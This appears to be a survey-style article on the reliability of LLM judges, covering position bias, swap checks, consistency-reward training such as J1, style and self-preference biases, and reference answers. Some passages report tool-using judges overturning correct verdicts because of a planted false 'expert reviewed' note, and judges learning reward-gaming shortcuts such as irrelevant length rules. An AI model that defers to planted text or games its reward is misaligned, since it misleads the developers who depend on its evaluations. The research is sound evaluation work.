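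On 150 claims labelled as conflicting in the dataset, the judges picked a side 21% to 48% of the time. The researcher then showed each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation and asked whether the evidence pointed both ways. The judge had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict on 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a check of whether the test worked on them.

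So these two judges could often find the opposing evidence when asked, but the test doesn't show whether they had considered it when they gave the original verdict.

In another test, each judge first listed the evidence on both sides, then gave its verdict with the list in view. This corrected at most about half of the earlier mistakes. When GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on a conflicting claim, its list included evidence against that side in 18 of 27 cases. Listing the evidence led it to wrongly pick a side on 17 fewer claims, but to wrongly answer "conflicting" on 11 more.

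These results depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable. Two people reviewed 20 claims and agreed on 10, but there was no claim that both considered conflicting. The judges also assessed one claim at a time, so the rates don't directly apply to comparisons of two answers.

Judges with tools can reach the right conclusion and then abandon it. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), judges that could run code and inspect files assessed whether AI agents had completed their tasks. A false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved successfully, then failed the agent because of the note.

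Another LLM classified the causes of these changes. In 75% of the harmful changes by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge had investigated and stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. In these cases the written record was more useful than the verdict, because a reader could see that the verdict didn't match the conclusion the judge had stated.

A program can catch some mismatches between a judge's reasons and its verdict if the judge records its findings in a fixed format. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the judge marks each passage as for or against the claim. The program accepts "supported" only if at least one passage is marked for the claim and none against it, and "refuted" only if at least one is marked against it and none for it. A pairwise judge could score each answer on each criterion, and a program could check that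 the declared winner has the higher total. This tests whether the judge's statements agree with each other, but the scores may still be wrong.

### Comparing the reasons from both orders

Comparing the two rationales from a swap check can reveal errors that the verdicts alone don't. The developer must first replace "Answer A" and "Answer B" in the rationales with X and Y, as with the verdicts.

If the verdict reverses, the reasons may show what the judge assessed differently in the two orders. In the parcel example, it might write in one order that X offers a refund and in the other that X offers none. One of these statements is false, and a reader can check X to see which. If the judge calls whichever answer comes first "more complete" and cites nothing specific, completeness probably had little to do with its choice.

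Comparing the reasons can also help when both orders produce the same verdict. A judge might choose X for its correct date in one order and for its friendly tone in the other. Both could have contributed to the verdict, so the difference doesn't prove that either rationale is unfaithful. But the developer can test each reason by changing the date and the tone separately.

Matching reasons in both orders are limited evidence of what decided the verdict, because a judge that prefers X for its length can write both times that X has more depth. Comparing the reasons also adds nothing when the judge receives the same written analyses in both orders, as in Zarei and colleagues' reflection method.

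## Can a judge be trained to give the same verdict in both orders?

Training makes judges reverse their verdicts less often when the order changes, but it hasn't eliminated the reversals. One 8-billion-parameter judge trained specifically for consistency still changed its verdict with the order on 28.7% of the pairs in a large test set. Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, because a judge can learn to make the same mistake in both orders.

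### Swapped copies of the training pairs

The simplest method is to train the judge on pairs in both orders. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected answers from 11 open models and had GPT-4 score them in pairs and explain its scores. They then trained Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4's judgments. To make a swapped copy of a pair, they exchanged the two answers, the two scores and the answer numbers in the explanation. Across a pair and its copy, both positions win equally often, so favouring one position doesn't help the judge match GPT-4's verdicts.

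With 3,500 training pairs, adding swapped copies raised the smallest judge's swap consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%. Its agreement with GPT-4 barely changed, from 75.9% to 76.5%. Using more data or a larger model improved consistency more. Without swapped copies, the smallest judge reached 82.6% when trained on 100,000 pairs, and the largest reached 85.2% when trained on 3,500.

The largest judge, trained on the full dataset with swapped copies and two other techniques, was consistent on 91.4% of pairs, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. A judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts can be more consistent than GPT-4 because each swapped copy ties the verdict to an answer instead of a position. But if GPT-4 chose the worse answer because of its position, the copy trains the judge to prefer that answer in both orders.

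JudgeLM gives its scores before its reasons. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that gave its reasons first, which was slightly more consistent (74.4% against 73.5%) but no more accurate.

### Learning from right and wrong reasoning

A judge can also learn from its own reasoning. The developer samples several judgments of a pair whose better answer is known, then sorts them by whether the verdict was correct. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (*Generative Reward Models*, 2024) found that training their judge to imitate only the correct judgments did not improve it. Its accuracy stayed at about 67% on data like its training data. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the correct judgments more likely relative to the incorrect ones, and accuracy rose to 73.9%, about the same as a scalar reward model.

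*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes EvalPlanner, in which the judge first writes an evaluation plan from the user's request alone, then applies the plan to both answers and names a winner. For each request, Saha and colleagues sampled five plans and applied each one eight times, four times in each answer order. They then used DPO to train the judge on pairs of right and wrong judgments made with the same plan and answer order.

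The parts of this method were tested on RewardBench with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. The untrained model was 84.0% accurate. Training it to give only a verdict raised accuracy to 86.2%, while training it to imitate correct reasoning raised accuracy to 86.8%. Adding DPO to the imitation training raised it to 90.5%, so most of the improvement again came from DPO, which contrasts right reasoning with wrong reasoning.

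Saha and colleagues included both orders to make the judge consistent. However, each DPO comparison involves only one order, so the training doesn't directly reward the judge for being right in both.

### How J1 rewards consistency

In 2025, several groups used reinforcement learning to train judges. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM a reward of 1 when it scored the best answer highest and −1 when it did not. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trained a judge to imitate the reasoning of stronger models, then gave it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Neither reward depends on whether the judge would reach the same verdict if the answers were swapped.

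Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, made the reward depend on both orders. The method works as follows:

1. Start with 22,000 synthetic pairs in which the better answer is known. For 17,000 requests from chatbot users, an LLM altered the request and answered the altered version, which produced a worse answer to the original. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer has the wrong result.
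2. Put both orders of each pair in the same training batch.
3. Have the judge write five judgments for each order, with its reasoning before its verdict.
4. Give a reward of 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, and 0 otherwise.
5. Make the judgments that earned more than the group's average more likely.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version with a plain correctness reward, which gives 1 for each correct verdict regardless of the verdict in the other order.

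The two rewards push the judge in different directions. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability of a correct verdict when the better answer comes first, and *p*<sub>2</sub> the probability when it comes second. If the verdicts are independent, the average rewards are:

$$\text{plain correctness} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{correct in both orders} = p_1 p_2$$

Suppose a judge that favours the first slot has *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.3. Under plain correctness, adding 0.1 to either probability raises the reward by 0.05. Under the consistency reward, adding 0.1 to *p*<sub>1</sub> raises the reward by 0.03, while adding it to *p*<sub>2</sub> raises the reward by 0.09, so the reward rises more when the judge improves in the order where it does worse.

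### What the consistency reward changed

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the judges on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs in subjects where a program or an answer key can identify the correct answer. The table covers judges with 8 billion parameters. The last column is 100% minus the previous two.

| Judge | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Verdict changes | Wrong in both orders |
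|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 54.7%, 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| EvalPlanner | 53.0%, 52.4% | 37.3% | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| J1, one random order per pair | 58.3%, 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| J1, both orders, plain reward | 59.2%, 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| J1, consistency reward | 58.4%, 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

Training J1 on both orders made almost no difference by itself. Neither slot wins more often in randomly ordered data, so the swapped copies had no overall imbalance to correct. The consistency reward raised position-consistent accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and cut reversals by 8.1 points, but accuracy in a single order hardly changed.

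The remaining 3.3 points went to pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders. The consistency reward made more of the judge's verdicts consistent, but the consistent verdicts were no more reliable. When the same answer won in both orders, the judge was right about 62% of the time with either reward.

The published percentages aren't fully consistent with each other, perhaps because some outputs had no usable verdict. Calculating the last column from the accuracies in each order gives an even larger increase in pairs judged wrongly in both orders, from 21.5% to 27.3%.

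EvalPlanner changed its verdict less often than any other judge in the table, but it was less accurate than the untrained Llama model in both orders. A comparison based only on reversal rates would have ranked it best.

On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, the consistency reward may have turned the position bias around instead of removing it. With the plain reward, J1 was 63.1% accurate in one order and 51.4% in the other. With the consistency reward, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%. Reversals fell only from 27.7% to 26.0%.

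### The comparison with a pointwise judge

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise judges on the same 22,000 pairs. These judges wrote their reasons and gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, and they earned a reward when the better answer scored higher. They score each answer separately, so changing the order can't reverse their verdict, but they can give both answers the same score.

On PPE Correctness, the pointwise judges appeared to do much better than the pairwise judges. At 8 billion parameters, the pointwise judge scored 53.8% and the pairwise judge 43.9%. At 70 billion, they scored 65.0% and 61.2%. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that pointwise judges do better on position-consistent accuracy, the stricter measure.

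However, this measure requires the pairwise judge to be right twice, while the pointwise judge only has to put two scores in the right order. A pairwise judge that is right in one order gets no credit, although its two verdicts together amount to a tie. A fairer comparison gives half credit for both reversals and tied scores, which is what a developer would get on average by tossing a coin to settle them:

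$$\text{half-credit accuracy} = \text{right} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{reversals or ties}$$

| Judge | Right | Reversals or ties | Sum | Half-credit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8B | 43.9% | 28.7% | 43.9 + 14.35 | 58.3% |
| Pointwise, 8B | 53.8% | 9.4% | 53.8 + 4.7 | 58.5% |
| Pairwise, 70B | 61.2% | 21.9% | 61.2 + 10.95 | 72.2% |
| Pointwise, 70B | 65.0% | 13.7% | 65.0 + 6.85 | 71.9% |

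The two formats perform almost equally well. The larger pairwise judge was also trained with the plain reward, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform with the consistency reward.

The same approach gives mixed results on JudgeBench. The pointwise judge scores higher at 8 billion parameters (61.7% to 58.4%), and the pairwise judge scores higher at 70 billion (70.3% to 68.3%). JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so neither gap is strong evidence.

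Pairwise and pointwise judges differ in how often they reach a verdict. On PPE Correctness, the larger pairwise judge picked the same winner in both orders on 78.1% of pairs and was right on 78.4% of those. The pointwise judge gave different scores on 86.3% of pairs and was right on 75.3% of those. A developer who can leave some pairs undecided gets fewer but slightly more reliable verdicts from the pairwise judge.

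Repeating the judgments helped the pointwise judges most, because averages of many scores rarely tie. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the larger pointwise judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%. The larger pairwise judge, run in a single order, reached 73.7% by taking the majority of 32 verdicts. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise judge was slightly more accurate, at 61.9% against the pointwise judge's 60.7%.

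### Rewarding agreement without correctness

J1's reward requires the judge's verdicts to be correct as well as the same in both orders. A reward for matching verdicts alone would be easier to set up because it needs no labels, but the judge could earn it in full by relying on any feature of the answers that stays the same when they are swapped, such as length.

The table shows the average reward for four ways of judging, in an invented training set where the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs.

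| What the judge does | Plain correctness | Correct in both orders | Same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Always picks the better answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reward for agreement alone doesn't distinguish between the last two judges, and it can make a judge worse. If a judge is right on a pair only 40% of the time in each order, its verdicts agree 52% of the time. If its accuracy fell to 30%, agreement would rise to 58%, so training would push its accuracy down further.

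The correctness condition removes most, but not all, of this problem. Suppose the judge can't tell which of two answers is better. If it guesses separately in each order, it will be right both times on a quarter of such pairs. If it always picks the longer answer, and length has nothing to do with quality, it will be right both times on half of them. J1's reward therefore favours a consistent but irrelevant rule over separate guesses. This could explain why the share of pairs wrong in both orders rose, although the study doesn't test whether the judge learned such a rule.

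*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes length bias as one result of a general tension between optimising a substitute reward and improving the reasoning the reward is meant to measure. Some evidence suggests that J1's training doesn't simply teach a preference for style. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges resist misleading style, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 73.4%, up from 54.0% before training, though this was the version trained with the plain reward.

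*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a judge for agreeing with itself, across repeated judgments and over the course of training, rather than with an external label. The judge gives eight verdicts on a pair, all in the same order, and each counts as −1 for answer 1 or +1 for answer 2. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels it assigned to that pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label.

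For example, if five of the eight verdicts favour answer 1, their average is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the total is +0.25 and the new label is answer 2. The three judgments for answer 2 get a reward of 1, and the five in the majority get −1. Judgments that match the label can also get a bonus of 0.1 if their reasons resemble those in the other judgments.

This reward doesn't compare the two orders, so a judge that always picked the first slot would agree with itself perfectly and get the full reward for its verdicts. Even so, training raised position-consistent accuracy, averaged over RewardBench and JudgeBench, from 59.9% for the untrained model (Qwen3-4B) to 65.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with human labels raised it to 61.3%.

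The result is weaker evidence for training without labels than it seems. Liang and colleagues say that the method needs no human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs, dropping those on which all eight of the model's verdicts were already correct.

Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the bonus for similar reasons with one for confident wording, which they measured by the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks fell from 68.2% to about 65.5%, which they attribute to the model becoming confident in wrong judgments.

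### Shuffled orders and written criteria

Training against a bias can overshoot and produce the opposite bias. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make models' reasoning less sensitive to misleading cues, and addresses this problem by penalising errors in both directions. A correct answer earns 1.0, while the penalty is 0.5 for following a wrong cue and 0.3 for going against a correct one. The method treats the order of the options as one of the biases to train against.

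*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a method that trains two models in turn. One writes a list of criteria from the user's request, and the other judges two answers against the list. During training, the judge sees the answers in random order and earns a reward for correct verdicts in the required format, but there is no reward for giving the same verdict in both orders.

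Xu, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on six test sets in the original order, with every pair swapped, and with a random mixture of the two. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three accuracies averaged 1.3 percentage points for Rubric-ARM, 4.6 and 6.2 for two versions of RM-R1, and 22.1 for another reasoning judge, RRM-7B. On one test set, RRM-7B's accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other.

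A judge can have a small accuracy gap between the orders and still reverse many verdicts, because it may favor the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. On PPE Correctness, the accuracy of J1 with the plain reward differed by only 0.8 points between the orders, but its verdict changed on 36.8% of pairs. Rubric-ARM's small gap shows that it had little overall preference for either slot, but its verdicts may still have reversed often.

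It's also unclear how much the random order contributed. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that used written criteria but no reinforcement learning, had an average gap of only 2.5 points, so the criteria or the examples it learned from may account for much of the stability.

Xu, Liu and colleagues still ran Rubric-ARM in both orders when they used it to train other models. For reinforcement learning, they averaged the two verdicts. For DPO, they kept only the pairs that got the same verdict in both orders.

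## Which errors survive when both orders agree?

A swap check can't expose a judge's preference for longer answers, or an arithmetic mistake it makes both times, because neither depends on the order of the answers. Such errors are common on hard questions. The best specially trained judge that Tan and colleagues tested on JudgeBench was a 70-billion-parameter model from Skywork. It picked the correct answer in both orders on 57.4% of pairs and reversed its verdict on 18.3%. It never called a tie, so it picked the wrong answer in both orders on the other 24.3%. If a developer discarded the reversals, about three in ten of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

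### Style that travels with the answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how much irrelevant features sway comparisons and separate scores. Their judges were four open models from 2024, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 or 72 billion. They had the judges compare each pair in both orders, combining the results, and rate each answer separately from 1 to 7. They read both kinds of verdict from the models' probabilities, without written reasons.

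Each judge first chose between two MT-Bench answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more accommodating, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. After the rewrite, the losing answer won about 35% of the comparisons, but it overtook the other answer in only 9% of cases when the judge scored them separately. Larger judges were no more resistant. The preference changed on 37.8% of pairs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 32.8% for the 3-billion-parameter one.

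These figures count changes, which may not be mistakes, since some users might reasonably prefer the new tone. A second experiment used 400 requests, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs". When both answers obeyed all three rules and differed only in style, the right verdict on rule-following was a tie. The pairwise judges declared a tie on 2% to 7% of these pairs, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to ignore length. When the answers were scored separately, the two scores were equal on 85% to 93% of the pairs.

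A coarse score can look robust because it detects few differences. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would tie every pair, whatever their tone. Tripathi and colleagues' experiment is relevant here because it used answers of unequal quality. One answer followed all three rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. Without any change in tone, both pairwise comparison and separate scoring usually ranked the better answer higher. When the worse answer sounded assertive, the pairwise comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two rules, while the accuracy of the separate scores hardly changed.

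So the scores did reflect a broken rule. The experiment doesn't show whether they would reflect smaller differences, and Whitehouse and colleagues' pointwise judges sometimes gave a right and a wrong answer the same score. Another result suggests that stable scores can be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench models by scores and by comparisons, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose much further in the comparison ranking than in the score ranking. But the scores had initially placed GPT-4 among the bottom three, which is hard to believe because it was the strongest of the six.

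Text that someone writes to please a judge can also win in both orders.

### Why comparing can make surface features count for more

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had offered an explanation a year earlier in *The Comparative Trap*. They cited psychological research in which people who compared options directly relied on superficial features, and they suspected that LLMs do something similar. For example, an interviewer who sees two candidates side by side may choose the more fluent speaker, even if the other has better technical skills.

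They tested this on 319 LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look good, and on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human label.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, separate scores | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
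| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparison did worse than scoring on the misleading pairs and better on the ordinary ones. Ties may explain part of its advantage on ordinary pairs, because whole-number scores are often equal even when people prefer one answer. On the misleading pairs, its disadvantage shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small for 2026 judges.

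Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the weakness of the worse answer. Their remedy, PREPAIR, therefore has the judge analyse each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other, and then compare the two answers given both analyses.

Analyzing each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the judge wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 68.7%, so most of the gain came from keeping the answers apart. GPT-4o judged just one more pair correctly out of 319. On ordinary pairs, the method lowered accuracy by about three points for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. It needs two extra calls per pair, although a developer can reuse an analysis when the same answer appears in another comparison.

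### Twelve biases in generative and scalar judges

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 generative judges with 7 scalar reward models on JudgeBiasBench, a test of 12 biases. The benchmark starts from pairs of answers with a human preference. For most of the biases, a model rewrote both answers so that the worse one had a misleading feature, such as a confident tone or a citation, and the better one lacked it. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

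Nine of the twelve biases concern the answers themselves, so swapping the order would not expose them. The other three apply only to judges that see both answers. They are position bias, bias from a phrase between the answers ("wait, wait, wait...let me think about it") that makes the second look like a correction of the first, and bias from a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. A swap would expose the first two. It would also expose the third if the claim identifies the preferred answer by position and stays the same after the swap.

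The table shows four of the nine biases and the average across all nine, weighted by the number of test pairs. The figures are percentages of originally correct verdicts.

| Judge | Type | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Statement of race | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 8.5 |
| o4-mini | Generative | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 14.1 |
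| Qwen3-8B | Generative | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 29.5 | 20.8 |
| Prometheus-7B | Generative, trained to judge | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 30.1 | 51.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 12.5 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 18.0 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3 reward model | Scalar | 30.8 | 40.4 | 18.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Writing reasons was neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting these features. The Skywork reward model, which returns only a number, lost about half as many correct verdicts as Qwen3-8B, a generative model of the same size and family. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Skywork's larger and cleaner training data. Prometheus, which writes out its judgments, did far worse than either.

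In the race test, Zhou and colleagues began the better answer with a statement of its writer's race. The Tulu reward model then no longer preferred the better answer in 55% of the pairs it had originally judged correctly. Some of this effect may come from a penalty for irrelevant opening sentences rather than racial bias, and a control with a neutral sentence would help separate the two.

The rates probably overstate the biases of the strongest judges. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so a large part of the change was not in the direction of the bias. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. The order of the answers may also have contributed to the generative judges' figures, since Zhou and colleagues mention running both orders only for other benchmarks.

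Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on pairs whose worse answer had a misleading feature. A generative judge built on Qwen2.5-7B then lost 10.8% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.7% after the same training without such pairs. A scalar reward model built on the same base lost 12.2%, compared with 30.4%. Including these pairs also lowered both models' JudgeBench scores by about four points.

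These judges may have learned to penalise the features instead of ignoring them. A judge that ignored them should be about equally accurate on the original and altered pairs, but the generative judge was 72.1% accurate on the original pairs and 77.4% on the altered ones. In most of the tests, the worse answer had the feature, so a judge that simply penalised confident or well-formatted answers would score well.

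A developer can also remove length differences before judging, as Zarei and colleagues did with their summaries. Correct answers in JudgeBench average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561, so a general preference for longer answers can't explain the many wrong verdicts there.

### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

A judge that favours its own writing will favour it in both orders. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for this bias to a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that LLMs can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a high rate of choosing them doesn't by itself show bias.

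*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a trusted score for the same answer, and counts only the difference as bias. Some of that difference may still not be bias, because a judge that failed a question may also be unable to tell which answer to it is wrong, and so pick its own by chance.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributed most measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. It measured how likely a judge was to choose its own answer on questions where that answer was wrong or inferior, then repeated the measurement with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model as a control. Self-preference is the amount by which the judge was more likely to choose its own answer than the control.

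On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4%, 23.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was 35.5%, only 0.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. When the study repeated Panickssery and colleagues' experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgment. Self-preference therefore seems real in some large models, but the early experiments were poor evidence of it.

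In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from what the judges scored. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluding two judges that barely varied their scores, they found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

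Labelling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its average score by about 0.4 points, whatever its real source. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. This is good evidence for hiding authorship, at least when judges score one item at a time. But hiding the label doesn't hide a recognisable style, which may be why it barely helped in the study of medical answers described earlier.

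Another remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, though this sometimes changes little. When *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of whether models try to prove false theorems, replaced its GPT-5-mini judge with Grok-4-Fast, the tested models' scores were almost identical. Arunkumar V excluded each judge's ratings of its own explanations, which changed no accuracy measure by more than 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

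A judge can also overrate models from its own family without favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models grade other models' answers to questions with known solutions. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Using a judge from another family helps only if that judge makes different mistakes, and often it doesn't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge. The median verdict of three LLMs from different companies repeated the error in 82 cases. Some of these may be errors in the human labels, but adding more LLMs to the panel would not correct the rest.

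### Problems the judge can't solve

Tan and colleagues had four judges solve the JudgeBench problems as well as judge the answers. Overall, the judges were about as accurate at solving as at judging. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. The gaps were larger in some subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%), but Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems and judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly.

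Different pairs are hard for different judges. When Claude wrote the answers for a new set of pairs, its accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%. GPT-4o, previously the weaker judge, reached 53.9% on the same pairs. Both are well above the 25% expected from guessing.

More reasoning helps with such problems. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 70.6% of the original JudgeBench pairs correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. The alternative is to give the judge the solution. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark single answers to mathematics, reasoning and finance questions as correct or incorrect. The table shows its agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect.

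| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Written by a person | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Giving GPT-4o its own answers as references made almost no difference on the questions it got wrong, where it most needed help. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's performance also depended on its own ability when it compared two answers.

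Reference answers written by a model need checking for the same reason. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of the 40 they examined to be wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero instead of 3. A judge that trusted this reference would mark a correct answer wrong in either order.

A newer model can have the same problem. In Gozel (2026), *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored programs that merge overlapping or touching intervals. Many of the programs also merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Opus found the faulty line, described its effect and gave it as a reason for full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs received high overall scores despite failing hidden tests. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge,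 only 4 of 96 did. When Gozel asked each judge to write the program, Opus wrote a correct one in one of three attempts and Haiku in all three.

Gozel then had Opus solve each task first and accept only programs that matched its solution. On the interval task, where its solution was correct, no faulty program received a high score. On another task, where its solution was wrong, the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The study covers only four small tasks, but a developer can easily run a similar check before relying on a judge, by having it solve a few of the problems and testing its solutions.

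The wording of the question matters too. Arunkumar V had GPT-6 Luna and two other models rate explanations of refused requests. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings were only slightly better than guessing at identifying which explanations told people how to get a different decision (0.56 to 0.62 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing). When asked instead whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the three, scored only 0.67. A better question is therefore not enough if the judge can't work out the answer.

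For code, running the program is often more reliable than asking a judge to read it. Gozel's hidden tests caught the interval bug on the first random input. The tests used in scoring had missed it because correct and faulty programs gave the same output on every input in those tests. Tools help only if the tests distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the judge acts on the results. Brown and colleagues' judges sometimes failed to act on them.

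## Do consistent verdicts give trustworthy win rates and rankings?

Consistent verdicts aren't enough for a trustworthy win rate, because a judge can favour the wrong model in both orders. The choice of rule for handling inconsistent pairs can also change a win rate by several points. Rankings are less sensitive to inconsistency, since a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on close answers can still put clearly different ones in the right order.

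### Agreement beyond chance

A developer usually starts by checking how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose the judge and the people each compare a new model with an old one on 100 questions.

| | People prefer the new model | People prefer the old model |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge prefers the new model** | 70 | 10 |
| **Judge prefers the old model** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 questions. But people preferred the new model 80 times, so a judge that always picked it would also agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

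$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the judge and the people chose independently. Each picks the new model 80% of the time, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. The judge that always picks the new model has a kappa of 0. If the people and the judge each split their choices evenly and still agreed on 80 questions, kappa would be 0.6.

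*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%.

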